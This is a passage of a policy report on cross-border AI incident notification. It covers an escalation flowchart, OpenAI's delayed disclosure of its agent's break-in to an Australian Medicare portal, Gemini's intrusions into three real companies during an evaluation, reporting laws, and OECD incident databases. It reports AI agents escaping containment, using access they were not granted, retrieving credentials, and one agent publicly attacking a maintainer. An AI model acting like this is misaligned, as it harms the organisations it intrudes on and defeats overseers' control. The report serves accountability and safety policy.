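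6. The harm was not spreading across borders. Continue.
7. No irreversible harm had consequences for other countries. Continue.
8. Misuse of the tokens could have caused level 4 or 5 harm, and other agent platforms could plausibly fail in the same way. Alert.

If thieves had used the tokens to make payments, the incident would have escalated at criterion 5, because the authors rate that harm at level 4 or 5. Nobody would have reached the near-miss question.

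Moltbook's access logs would show whether anyone else had reached the database before the researchers did, so the choice between an alert and an escalation depends on records that one company holds. The authors leave open who should run the flowchart, and the criteria have no deadline. The health regulations, by contrast, require every country to have an office that WHO can reach at any hour. A developer could apply some of the criteria itself, but the authors accept that only a central body with data from several companies could spot the same behaviour in different models.

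### Results from ten incidents

The authors applied the criteria to ten real incidents, including Moltbook. Five escalated, two led to alerts and three ended in a discard.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored spies' use of Anthropic's Claude Code against infrastructure in several countries (2025) | Escalate | Level 4 harm |
| Sexualised images of real people, including children, from xAI's Grok (2026) | Escalate | Harm in at least 12 jurisdictions |
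| Psychological harm among chatbot users (2025 onwards) | Escalate | Irreversible harm across borders |
| Russian military intelligence's influence campaign (2024–2026) | Escalate | Combined harm at level 4 or 5 |
| Russian disinformation planted in AI training data (from 2024) | Escalate | Combined harm at level 4 or 5 |
| Moltbook database exposure (2026) | Alert | Near miss |
| An AI agent's published attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work (2026) | Alert | Could be severe if repeated at scale |
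| Alleged ricin plot in India (2025) | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets (2024) | Discard | Military use |
| School shooting in Canada by a ChatGPT user (2026) | Discard | AI did not cause it |

The criteria worked best for distinct, severe events in which AI had a traceable role. They worked less well for harm that accumulates across thousands of separate conversations, where nobody can establish what would have happened to each user without the chatbot.

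### Four faults in existing rules

Gomez and colleagues also compared their criteria with the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, and found design faults that could keep incidents from coming to light. The longer paper and *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a summary for general readers by Gomez and Machado, both list three faults. The shorter paper adds a fourth.

Many existing triggers require confirmed harm. Under SB 53, for example, theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, but the developer may see the theft and never learn of the harm. The proposal also cites the Canadian shooting. OpenAI had closed the user's account over violent activity but did not alert the police, because it judged that the case did not meet its threshold for a credible and imminent risk. However, the proposal's flowchart excludes this case at criterion 1,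 since ChatGPT was a possible source of warning and not a cause. The proposal would therefore not have got the US company's information to the Canadian police, who could have used it.

Existing laws also assess each incident separately. At the peak, Grok users produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. The authors would rate a single image at level 2 or 3, and neither law has a rule for adding such cases together.

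Some thresholds are impossible to measure in time. The EU Act, for example, covers breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Before a developer could use this as a trigger, someone would have to list the relevant obligations, decide what counts as a breach of each, and work out how a breach would appear in the developer's data. The paper recommends agreeing on measurable substitutes in advance. Clear numerical thresholds can still exclude serious incidents. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so a failure that killed 40 people could fall below it. The paper's severity scale suits casualties and financial losses, but the paper calls it "essentially non-functional" for large-scale manipulation and psychological harm. The scale also makes no adjustment when the victims are children.

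The fourth fault, which the authors acknowledge their own flowchart shares, is to treat continuing harm as a single event. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Harm of this kind has no clear beginning or end. Once officials establish that it crosses borders, criterion 6 is permanently satisfied, and the resulting escalation soon stops telling officials anything new. The authors would instead set a baseline and respond to abnormal rises, as financial regulators do with fraud losses. Companies would first need common categories. Anthropic measures how often conversations could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, which overlaps with OpenAI's measure but isn't the same.

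### Severity and the need for other countries

A more basic problem is that the flowchart partly confuses how severe an incident is with whether other countries need to be involved. Criterion 5 escalates incidents involving severe harm even if the developer, the deployer and every victim are in one country with the means to investigate. Yet elsewhere in the paper, Gomez and colleagues call a severe incident within one country's capacity "a domestic matter". The nuclear convention avoids this contradiction by leaving the severity of domestic harm out of its test.

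Confirmed harm in two countries is enough to meet criterion 6, however minor the harm. On a literal reading, a chatbot that misquotes a refund policy to one customer in France and another in Spain would require international mobilisation. None of the ten test cases was a minor cross-border incident of this kind, so the tests could not have revealed this problem.

More importantly for an investigation, no criterion covers where the evidence is. The authors say they want to identify incidents that need international cooperation "to investigate or respond effectively", but their questions are mostly about containing harm. For example, the OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare portal would probably lead to an alert at most if officials rated the harm below level 4, the harm was over and confined to Australia, and OpenAI could confirm that it had control of the agent. Australian investigators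 would still need records from OpenAI, which is in the US.

Criterion 6 does include a question about whether the affected country has enough capacity to respond, which might catch such a case. But the paper is inconsistent about the effect of the answer. In the main description it has no effect, in an appendix a lack of capacity leads to escalation, and in the discussion it leads to an alert.

It would also help to ask whether the affected country needs evidence or expertise from another country to establish the cause. If so, that other country should at least receive an alert. In the invented case of the drug-dosing assistant, officials in country D could answer yes as soon as they suspected the software, even if they didn't know about the patients in E.

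### What an independent trial would need

The authors chose the ten incidents, applied their own criteria and judged the results. They picked cases to cover many kinds of risk and to find weak points. That suits a design exercise, but it means the rate of five escalations in ten does not show how often governments would escalate in practice. Some of the cases also overlap, because the planting of disinformation in training data was part of the wider Russian campaign.

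Some results conflict with the written criteria. The authors discarded the Israeli case as military, although criterion 2 has no exclusions and they estimated the incident's severity at level 5. They discarded the ricin plot because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, although criterion 1 keeps an incident open while the evidence is weak. Applied as written, the criteria would have produced six escalations, two alerts, one discard and one case on hold.

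The severity ratings are inconsistent too. In one passage, the Grok images are escalated because of their combined severity. In another, the combined harm reaches only level 3, and they are escalated because of their spread. The psychological harm is rated level 4 in an appendix but lower in the main text. Officials in different countries probably won't agree on a rating either, given that a single team was inconsistent.

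Gomez and colleagues also had the benefit of hindsight. Intelligence analysts and journalists linked the parts of the Russian campaign months or years after the events. By then the 30-to-90-day windows could already have closed, and the flowchart has no way to reopen them. The authors accept that ten cases can't represent every risk and that other assessors might decide differently, and they propose exercises with policymakers, developers and the public.

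A proper trial of the flowchart would use one fixed version. People who did not help write it would draw incidents at random from several databases and add near misses and minor cross-border cases. Teams from different governments and companies would then assess the incidents separately, using only what someone in their position could have known after one day, three days and a month. The organisers should compare the teams' answers on every criterion, because two teams can reach the same outcome for incompatible reasons.

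The organisers would also need a standard to check the outcomes against. A separate panel with the full facts could decide beforehand which incidents needed another country's help, and the organisers could then count missed cases and false alarms separately. False alarms matter more here than in public health, because escalating means mobilising other governments, not just sending WHO a confidential notice.

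Ten cases would be far too few to test the criteria. If the criteria gave the right answer for ten randomly chosen incidents, the true error rate could still be as high as 26%, at a 95% confidence level. If they were tested on a hundred incidents and all hundred answers were right, that limit would be about 3%.

The same teams should also try a shorter test with two questions: could the harm reach another country, and does anyone need evidence from abroad? If they missed no more cases with this test than with the eight-criterion flowchart, the flowchart would not be worth the extra time.

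## Notifying the affected country

Australia found out in September 2026, from an email to a public inbox, that one of OpenAI's agents had broken into a government website almost three months earlier. In November the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case, so most of the delays now have exact dates.

### The Medicare portal breach

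In June, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The agent struggled to find the figures. It gained non-public access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved internal files, login credentials and aggregate statistics. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

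Most of the timeline below comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on the tabled documents. The last two rows rely on ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relays the Guardian's reporting.

| Date (Australian Eastern time) | Event | Time since the previous event | Whose delay |
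|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5am | The agent gets into the portal | – | – |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | Up to 54 days | OpenAI's, though Australian agencies missed the breach too |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | At least 29 days | OpenAI's |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Services Australia finds the email | 35½ hours | Shared |
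| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 4 days | Services Australia's |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber and AI bodies learn of the incident | 4 days | The Australian government's |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details, and officials hold a technical briefing with the company | 3 days | The Australian government's |
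| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach | 2 days | The Australian government's |

The prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened, and OpenAI sent nothing for the first 83 days. For up to 54 days, OpenAI seems not to have known about the breach. It found it only by reviewing "billions" of agent runs after its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI alone was responsible for the next 29 days of delay, about three-quarters of the time between the company's internal record and the news reaching the prime minister's office.

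The other nine days passed inside the Australian government. OpenAI had written to an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. They found the email on a Friday afternoon, and the tabled documents record no further work until Monday, when the cybersecurity team began checking and fixing the vulnerability. According to Bot Mutiny, the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, on 15 September. The news took about four more days to reach the National Office of Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. OpenAI had offered a briefing in its first email, but nobody accepted for 12 days. Gallagher said that until that briefing, the government had not been confident it knew what the agent had been doing.

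OpenAI's agents had also been active on the websites of three other Australian public bodies. According to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company told the Victorian health department on 10 September, the same day it told Services Australia. It told the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales on 18 September and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, although it had identified all of this activity in mid-August. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said that Altman did not mention the activity.

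### What OpenAI and Australia did next

OpenAI apologized on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The company said it had waited because it wanted to give the government a full account. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) quotes the company's admission that it "should have shared preliminary findings sooner" and should have kept the agencies updated.

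At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, lawmakers asked Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, why the company had chosen that inbox. He said that staff saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, but that in retrospect it would have been better to go directly to government officials. White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, also reports that Kwon said OpenAI now reports data security incidents immediately. The company has cut off live internet access in the research environments concerned, and says its current monitoring would have detected the agent's activity and alerted staff at once.

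The Australian government closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. It also set up a taskforce and ordered a "rapid review" by its agencies, and it plans AI safety legislation for 2027. OpenAI is setting up a separate taskforce of local experts who don't work for the company. The experts are due to propose better reporting rules by the end of 2026.

Albanese also announced an inquiry into whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and how Australia's security agencies had failed to detect the breach. Unlike an aviation inquiry, this one seeks both to assign blame and to prevent a recurrence. The threat of charges may discourage the next company from giving early, candid notice.

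### The Gemini incidents

In May 2026, Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three private companies during a security exercise run by Irregular, an outside evaluation firm. The exercise featured a fictional company with the same name as a real one, and the model had internet access that Irregular had not intended. Irregular's spokesperson said the firm notified the relevant AI developers in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal approached it.

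Roughly two to three months therefore passed between the incidents and Irregular's notice, and another seven or eight weeks passed before Google said anything in public. Google was responsible for the second delay, but responsibility for the first is harder to assign because, according to a source who spoke to Sabin, Irregular and the developers it worked for had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards.

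A public announcement is different from a notice to the victim. Google says it contacted the three businesses, but Sabin does not say when it did so or which countries they are in. If any of them is outside the United States, its government may well have learned of the incident from a newspaper.

Google's reason for staying silent is relevant to drafting a notification rule. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026), Google did not consider the episode "misalignment" because the model had mistaken the businesses for part of the exercise and stopped when it detected the error. That may be a fair description of the model, but the businesses still had an intruder in their systems.

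OpenAI similarly decided that the agents' activity involving the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare did not meet its disclosure criterion, because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". But the agents had also tried and failed to get past the institute's access controls, and the institute would presumably have wanted to know about this near miss.

### Existing reporting duties

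Fischer and Presta point out that no US federal law clearly requires developers to report events like these. The EU and three US states have reporting laws, but none of them would have obliged OpenAI to tell Australia.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Would the Medicare breach have qualified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (the most powerful general-purpose models) | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities in the EU | Without undue delay | Doubtful |
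| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | The market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No |
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Almost certainly not |
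| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | State authorities | 72 hours | Almost certainly not |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from 2027) | State authorities | 72 hours | Almost certainly not |

Article 55 comes closest to covering the breach, but the breach may not count as a serious incident. Nobody died or fell ill, and the agent did not seriously disrupt critical infrastructure. It reached no personal records, so a violation of fundamental rights law would be hard to show, and the damage to property was probably too small to count as serious. Under the European Commission's guidelines, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, which could bring the case within the article, but the guidelines aren't binding. The article also may not cover an experimental model that OpenAI never put on the market. Its deadline, "without undue delay", is vague, though the EU's voluntary code of practice gives companies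 between 2 and 15 days to report, depending on the type of harm.

Article 73 applies to high-risk systems on the EU market, such as those that screen job applicants, so it didn't cover OpenAI's research agent. It is still the best model of the five because it requires companies to report an incident to the authorities where it happened. A US company whose high-risk system injures a patient in France has to tell the French authorities, even if its headquarters, engineers and servers are all in California. But the rule covers only incidents in the EU, so it wouldn't require the company to tell anyone in Australia if the same injury happened in Sydney.

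The Medicare breach almost certainly meets none of SB 53's triggers. It injured nobody, it was far below the thresholds for catastrophic harm, and OpenAI's account does not describe the agent deceiving the company. The New York and Illinois laws use essentially the same definition, and Fischer and Presta find that no agent's escape so far has clearly met it. SB 53's 24-hour notice goes to an "appropriate" authority, which a company could read to include foreign police. But the law doesn't expressly require notifying them, and the breach put no life at risk.

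Even a broader definition would have helped Australia only a little, because the reports would have gone to US state officials rather than the Australian government. If the breach had qualified and the reporting periods had started on 12 August, reports would have been due by 15 August in New York and Illinois and by 27 August in California, two weeks before OpenAI's email.

Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, has cautioned that AI companies calling for new rules "don't know the extent to which they are regulated already", and White quotes her as saying that existing cybersecurity frameworks are directly relevant. She may be right about much of what these companies do, but the government evidently thinks it needs a new law on notification.

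Other countries could follow Australia and write their own notification rules. OpenAI has customers in Australia and sent a senior executive to Sydney to apologise, so a fine there would probably have some effect. A small country where the company earns almost nothing has much less leverage. Developers would also face dozens of different deadlines and forms in the first days after an incident, when they have the least time to spare. A common rule would avoid both problems, if governments could agree on one.

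### Choices in a notification rule

The developer should have the main duty to notify the affected country, since only OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach. Given the Gemini case, an evaluator, cloud host or deployer that finds an incident first should have to tell the developer at once. If the developer doesn't confirm within a day that it has notified the affected country, the party that found the incident should do so itself.

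In aviation, one government notifies another. Companies can move faster, but a notice from a government is easier to believe. When Services Australia received an unexpected email about a security vulnerability, it sensibly spent time checking that the vulnerability was real. A developer could write directly to the affected state and send a copy to an authority in its own country, whose officials would then telephone the affected state to confirm that the notice was genuine. The copy should leave out the technical details because, although Australia might not mind US officials knowing about an unrepaired weakness in its government systems, many other countries would.

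The affected organisation needs the notice because it has to repair the damage. A national contact point also needs it, because no single organisation can see the whole incident. OpenAI's agents had been active on the sites of two federal and two state bodies, which were notified on three different dates. An official who received all four notices together in August could have seen immediately that the incident was more than a technical problem at one agency.

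The deadline for notifying the affected country should run from when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its system caused harm or gained unauthorised access there. If it runs from the end of the company's investigation, the company controls the deadline. A limit of 72 hours seems reasonable for an incident that is over, and 24 hours for one that is continuing or has left a weakness that others could use. The Medicare breach would fall under the 24-hour limit. OpenAI knew about the weakness by 12 August, but Services Australia did not start fixing it until 14 September, so the portal stayed exposed for at least 33 days after OpenAI could have warned its owner.

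Logs showing that an agent probably reached a non-public system should be enough evidence for the developer to notify the affected country. The developer shouldn't need to know the cause, or decide whether the model was misaligned, before it sends a notice. Requiring an urgent notice for each failed attempt could overwhelm the contact point with trivial reports, so a periodic summary would be better for those.

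Notices of AI incidents should go to an office that senders can reach at any hour, like those that countries keep for disease outbreaks. Services Australia had a round-the-clock cyber security operations centre, but OpenAI's email went to an inbox that nobody was watching. The rule should require the recipient to acknowledge a notice within, say, four hours, and require the sender to telephone if no acknowledgement arrives. OpenAI would then have known before 7am on 10 September that nobody had seen its message. The recipient should also have a deadline, perhaps 24 hours, for passing the notice to the national cyber and AI bodies.

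If OpenAI had followed these rules from 12 August, Services Australia would have received a warning by 13 August and the national bodies by 14 August, 36 days sooner than they did. The rules would not have shortened the 54 days before that, because nobody had yet noticed the incident. The better monitoring OpenAI has promised could therefore save more time than any deadline, provided it works as the company describes.

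### Early notice and incomplete facts

OpenAI had some reason to wait. A company that reports every suspicious log entry will send many false alarms, and officials who receive too many will stop reading them carefully. An early notice can also contain errors that lead the recipient to look in the wrong place. News of an unrepaired weakness may leak, and a company facing possible prosecution will worry about how its first guesses will sound in court. The tabled messages show that government staff, for their part, feared OpenAI would go public before they were ready.

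But in this case OpenAI spent at least 29 days on its full account, and the notice was still inaccurate. OpenAI reported on 10 September that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Less than three weeks later, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved from Services Australia. Stolen credentials need to be changed before someone else uses them, but nobody reading the first email would have had a reason to change them.

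A developer investigating alone also lacks some of the evidence. OpenAI could see what its agent had done, but only the portal's owner could check whether anyone else had used the same weakness, or judge how much the exposed files mattered. Marles later described the information as "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public. An earlier warning might therefore have prevented little harm, but OpenAI could not have been sure of that in August without asking the Australians.

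Aviation notices are sent in stages, and Article 73 also allows an incomplete first report. For AI incidents, a first warning could go out within the 24 or 72 hours, a fuller account within perhaps two weeks, and corrections whenever the facts change. Keeping the first warning confidential, as in the international health rules, would reduce the harm from a false alarm. A law could also exempt honest mistakes in that warning from penalties, while still punishing a company that withheld something it knew.

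With staged notices, a company could meet the deadline with a message too vague to act on. The rule should therefore require the notice to state at least the system affected, what the agent is known to have reached, whether the security weakness is still open, what the developer has not yet checked, and the name and telephone number of an engineer who can answer questions. It should also ask for the time of the incident in Coordinated Universal Time. The agent entered the Medicare portal on the morning of 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in San Francisco, and published accounts give both dates. ABC News gave the date as 18 July, so an administrator relying on its report would have searched the server logs for the wrong month.

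## Recording incidents so that countries can compare them

If two governments each receive a notice about the same company's agent, working out whether the incidents have a common cause is much easier if both governments describe incidents in the same terms. An OECD expert group has worked on a common way to describe incidents since January 2023, and has produced definitions, a monitor that follows the news and a reporting form.

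### The OECD's definitions and monitor

The OECD's 2024 definitions class near misses, and dangerous situations in which nothing has happened yet, as hazards, not incidents. Both hazards and incidents can be a series of events.

The monitor applies these definitions to press reports. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the process as it stood in September 2025:

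1. Event Registry, a news service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the groups tagged with AI topics, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model discards the groups that look irrelevant. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label.
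4. Another model reads three articles from different outlets, writes a title and summary, and fills in fields such as country and type of harm.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries most similar to the new one, and a model decides whether any of them belong together.

On 2 December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards. It is hard to know what this number measures. The previous day's entries include a former OpenAI researcher's warning that asset prices could collapse, a credit rating agency's stress test, and a plan to put a data centre into orbit. The monitor classes all three as hazards. This is defensible under the definition of a hazard, but an official looking for near misses would have to separate them from forecasts.

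The monitor also has trouble deciding where one incident ends and another begins. It has at least four entries on the OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face:

- In OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), dated 25 July, one agent attacks one company from 11 to 13 July.
- In OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), dated 28 July, there are two models and five victims.
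- In OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), from the same day, there is one agent again. The second victim is a customer of Modal Labs, whose core platform was unharmed.
- In OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), dated 31 July, Modal itself is among the companies breached.

The likely reason is that the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles will probably appear under a separate event. The monitor has also made the opposite error of combining separate events. One entry from 1 December 2026 covers both a test on a simulated network in Britain and real attacks on Canadian government services, and lists the country as the United Kingdom. A separate entry covers the Canadian attacks alone.

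The OECD doesn't verify the news reports. The model writes each summary when it first adds the event, so the entry may never include later corrections. If one of the three articles about the Medicare breach had been the ABC News report with the wrong month, the entry could have kept that error.

### The 2025 reporting form

The common reporting framework is meant for people who know about an incident directly. The OECD began with 88 criteria from four sources: its system for classifying AI, its portal for product recalls, its monitor, and the AI Incident Database. It kept the ten criteria that appeared in at least three of the four and added 19 to fill gaps.

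The table below lists all 29 criteria in the OECD's eight groups and marks the seven mandatory ones "required". The answers are those Services Australia might have given for the Medicare portal breach, based on the public accounts. The last column shows what an investigator would still need.

| Group | Criterion | Answer for the Medicare breach | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 1. Title (required) | OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare statistics portal | – |
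| | 2. Description (required) | An agent researching medicine spending retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics | The agent's actions in order |
| | 3. How AI was related (required) | Direct cause | Why the agent went beyond public data |
| | 4. Submitter (required) | Services Australia, a government body | – |
| | 5. Date | 19 June 2026, Australian time | – |
| | 6. Country | Australia | – |
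| | 7. Supporting material (required) | OpenAI's statements and the emails tabled in parliament | The agent's logs and the portal's server logs |
| | 8. System and version | An unreleased experimental model | The exact version |
| | 9. Developer or deployer | OpenAI, as both | – |
| Harm details | 10. Severity (required) | Incident, or arguably hazard | An agreed test for choosing |
| | 11. Harm type (required) | Property; public interest | – |
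| | 12. Amount of harm | Unknown | Repair costs, and whether anyone else used the same weakness |
| | 13. Unintended or wrongful use | No, the assigned task was legitimate | – |
| People and planet | 14. Affected stakeholders | Government | – |
| | 15. Effects on human rights | None established | – |
| | 16. OECD AI principles | Digital security; safety | – |
| Economic context | 17. Industry | Public administration | – |
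| | 18. Business function | Research and development | – |
| | 19. Critical infrastructure | Possibly government operations | – |
| | 20. Breadth of deployment | Internal research | – |
| Data and input | 21. Link to training data | Unknown | Training records |
| AI model | 22. Link to the model | Likely, since it lacked some usual safeguards | Which safeguards, and whether they would have helped |
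| | 23. Usage rights | Restricted access | – |
| | 24. Several AI systems interacting | Unknown | Records of any other agents involved |
| Task and output | 25. Task | Pursuing a goal | The full instructions |
| | 26. Autonomy | Apparently high | The agent's permissions |
| Other information | 27. Action taken | Australia closed the portal; OpenAI cut off live internet access in the research environments | Who decided what, and when |
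| | 28. Steps to reproduce | Unknown | The original setup, for a safe rerun |
| | 29. Additional information | OpenAI gave notice 83 days later | – |

The date, country, system and developer are all optional, although officials would most need these four facts to match one country's report with another's. In the invented case of the drug-dosing assistant, hospitals in D and E could each submit a valid report without naming the product, and only the wording of their descriptions would suggest a connection. The OECD expects some users of the form to make more criteria mandatory, and these four would be a sensible start.

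A nurse who reports a wrong dose would know the name of the product and roughly when the dose appeared, but probably not which version of the model was running. The developer could look up the version from those details if it had kept the records.

There is no clear example of a government using the form. The framework encourages national authorities to test it but names none that have adopted it. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, a record of a discussion in February 2026, still refers to the framework as "emerging". At that discussion, Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, said coordinated transparency and incident reporting were among the most critical safety infrastructure to develop for advanced AI.

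The OECD also planned to let anyone submit reports to the monitor through the form. That feature was still in development in September 2025, and in December 2026 the monitor's front page still described the monitor as a test version of an automated media monitor. The OECD's main addition in 2026 was the paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, which sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks whether each theme's share of coverage is rising, falling or intermittent. The paper is useful for studying press attention but adds nothing about what caused the incidents.

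### Monitoring and investigating

A completed form would let an official in another country recognise the Medicare breach, count it and look for similar cases, but it wouldn't explain why the agent broke in. Even the answer "direct cause" is only the submitter's opinion on the day of the report, so investigators should treat it as a hypothesis. The OECD accepts this limit and says authorities may want further guidelines for collecting information about causes from people with "privileged access".

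Sidhu and colleagues describe the technical and organisational evidence that would be needed. The technical evidence covers how people used the system, what an agent did, and any changes to its task or permissions. The organisational evidence includes changes to the design after release, written safeguards, and the people who approved or escalated decisions.

The OECD form has a field for the model's version, and a submitter could attach logs as supporting material. It has no field for permissions or the chain of decisions, which both matter in the Medicare case. Someone at OpenAI let an experimental model without the usual safeguards use the live internet. Australia then waited 29 days for a notice, either because someone decided it could wait or because no one made a decision. An inquiry with only the agent's logs might explain the break-in but miss these human choices.

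Adding all of this to the public form would be a mistake, because a report is most useful when someone can complete it in an hour, and permissions or logs may reveal unrepaired weaknesses. It would be better to add one field for who holds each kind of evidence and how long they will keep it. An investigator could then ask for the logs before someone deletes them.

Some evidence may never have been recorded, and a form filled in later can't supply it. Sidhu and colleagues note that the memory systems of AI agents may not keep enough information to reconstruct an incident, that deployers can't always monitor what users put into a model, and that logging users' data raises privacy concerns.

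### Public databases that don't match

Independent groups also keep public databases. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) compared two of them, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, by examining their data and submitting an incident to each. The first held 657 incidents in May 2024, and the second, which also collects controversies, held 905.

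AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database had only six fields in common: the identification number, title, description, date, deployer and developer. Only AIAAIC recorded the country, the industry and the system's name, and only the AI Incident Database recorded who was allegedly harmed. Someone could therefore search AIAAIC for incidents in Kenya and the AI Incident Database for incidents that allegedly harmed patients, but couldn't run either search across both. Of the six shared fields, only the title and description are also mandatory on the OECD form.

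The databases also differed in what they included. Agarwal and Nene looked at six AIAAIC entries from 2024 and thought three might not qualify as incidents, depending on the definition. One of the three concerned scientific journals that had published papers with AI-written introductions.

Sidhu and colleagues distinguish between inconsistent definitions and inconsistent categories. Definitions need to agree because they determine who has to report what, but categories can differ without much harm, since a database can sort incidents both by cause and by the harm done. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes but has not applied any of them to all its entries, so a search by cause will miss some cases. Categories also go out of date. A scheme based on the AI methods of ten years ago would put most of today's incidents under "other".

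The Medicare breach is hard to classify. The AI Incident Database lists it as Incident 1707, with five news reports, and would include it even as a near miss. Under the OECD's definition, it is an incident only if it caused harm. The monitor has treated unauthorised access to a network as harm to property, which would make the breach an incident, but an official who noticed that the agent reached no patient records could reasonably choose "hazard". If governments exchanged only cases marked "incident", that official's report would not be shared.

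Without waiting for a single worldwide definition of an AI incident, governments could record the facts on which the definitions differ: whether harm occurred, what kind, and whether the same failure could plausibly have caused worse harm. Each country could then apply its own label, and other countries could still find the case.

### What news reports miss

The OECD's monitor and the main public databases depend heavily on the press. The Medicare breach became public 97 days after it happened, so no news monitor could have recorded it before then. Google confirmed the Gemini incidents only after a newspaper asked. An incident that a company settles quietly with its victim may never be recorded. Most near misses won't be either, because they give reporters little to write about. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although other high-risk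 industries collect them routinely.

Coverage also depends on language and on who looks for incidents. Agarwal and Nene found that the leading sources in the AI Incident Database were American and European newspapers, and that four named people had submitted about half of the incidents. In AIAAIC, 47% of entries concerned the United States alone, compared with 2.3% for India. The United States has many of the largest AI companies, but India has about four times as many people, so some of this difference must come from where the contributors and their newspapers are based.

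According to a roundup from the AI Incident Database (2026), much of the work behind its 109 new entries for February to April went into finding older incidents missed earlier, especially outside English-language media. An editor ran concentrated searches of news and fact-checking sites in south-eastern Europe and the Balkans. These searches improve the database, but the resulting jump in entries from the Balkans reflects the editor's effort and not necessarily any change there.

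Trends over time are just as hard to read. Reports in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to TIME, which attributes part of the rise to greater media attention. In the OECD's monitor, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true, but neither measures failures per thousand uses of a system, which is the rate a safety official would want and which requires usage figures that only companies could supply.

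### Singapore's proposed pilot

On 28 October 2026, at an online meeting of leaders hosted by Finland and Norway, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a way to collect incidents that neither journalists nor developers report. The European Commission and 22 countries took part. Wong said that most of what is known about the safety of the most advanced models comes from their developers, but that governments and businesses using the models also see failures and near misses. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), he said these can reveal significant risks "even if no actual harm has occurred" and may fall outside existing reporting requirements.

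Interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and on what information to share. They would then explore how to collect and exchange reports securely, and identify the practical difficulties, before considering a wider framework. Joining would be voluntary, and the exchange would respect legitimate security and commercial concerns, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), which summarises the text from the Prime Minister's Office. Wong also wanted small groups of countries from different regions to lead, and asked them to build on existing work.

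The idea had some history in Singapore. Earlier in the year its digital minister warned that countries may come to rely on AI systems that they "do not control and cannot fully inspect" (*Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026)). In September another minister, Tan Kiat How, told a forum on China that countries with different regulations could still find common ground on incident reporting (Lee, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026)).

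Little has followed so far. Finland and Norway announced expert-level talks but gave no timetable, and they did not say in their statement that anyone had accepted the pilot.

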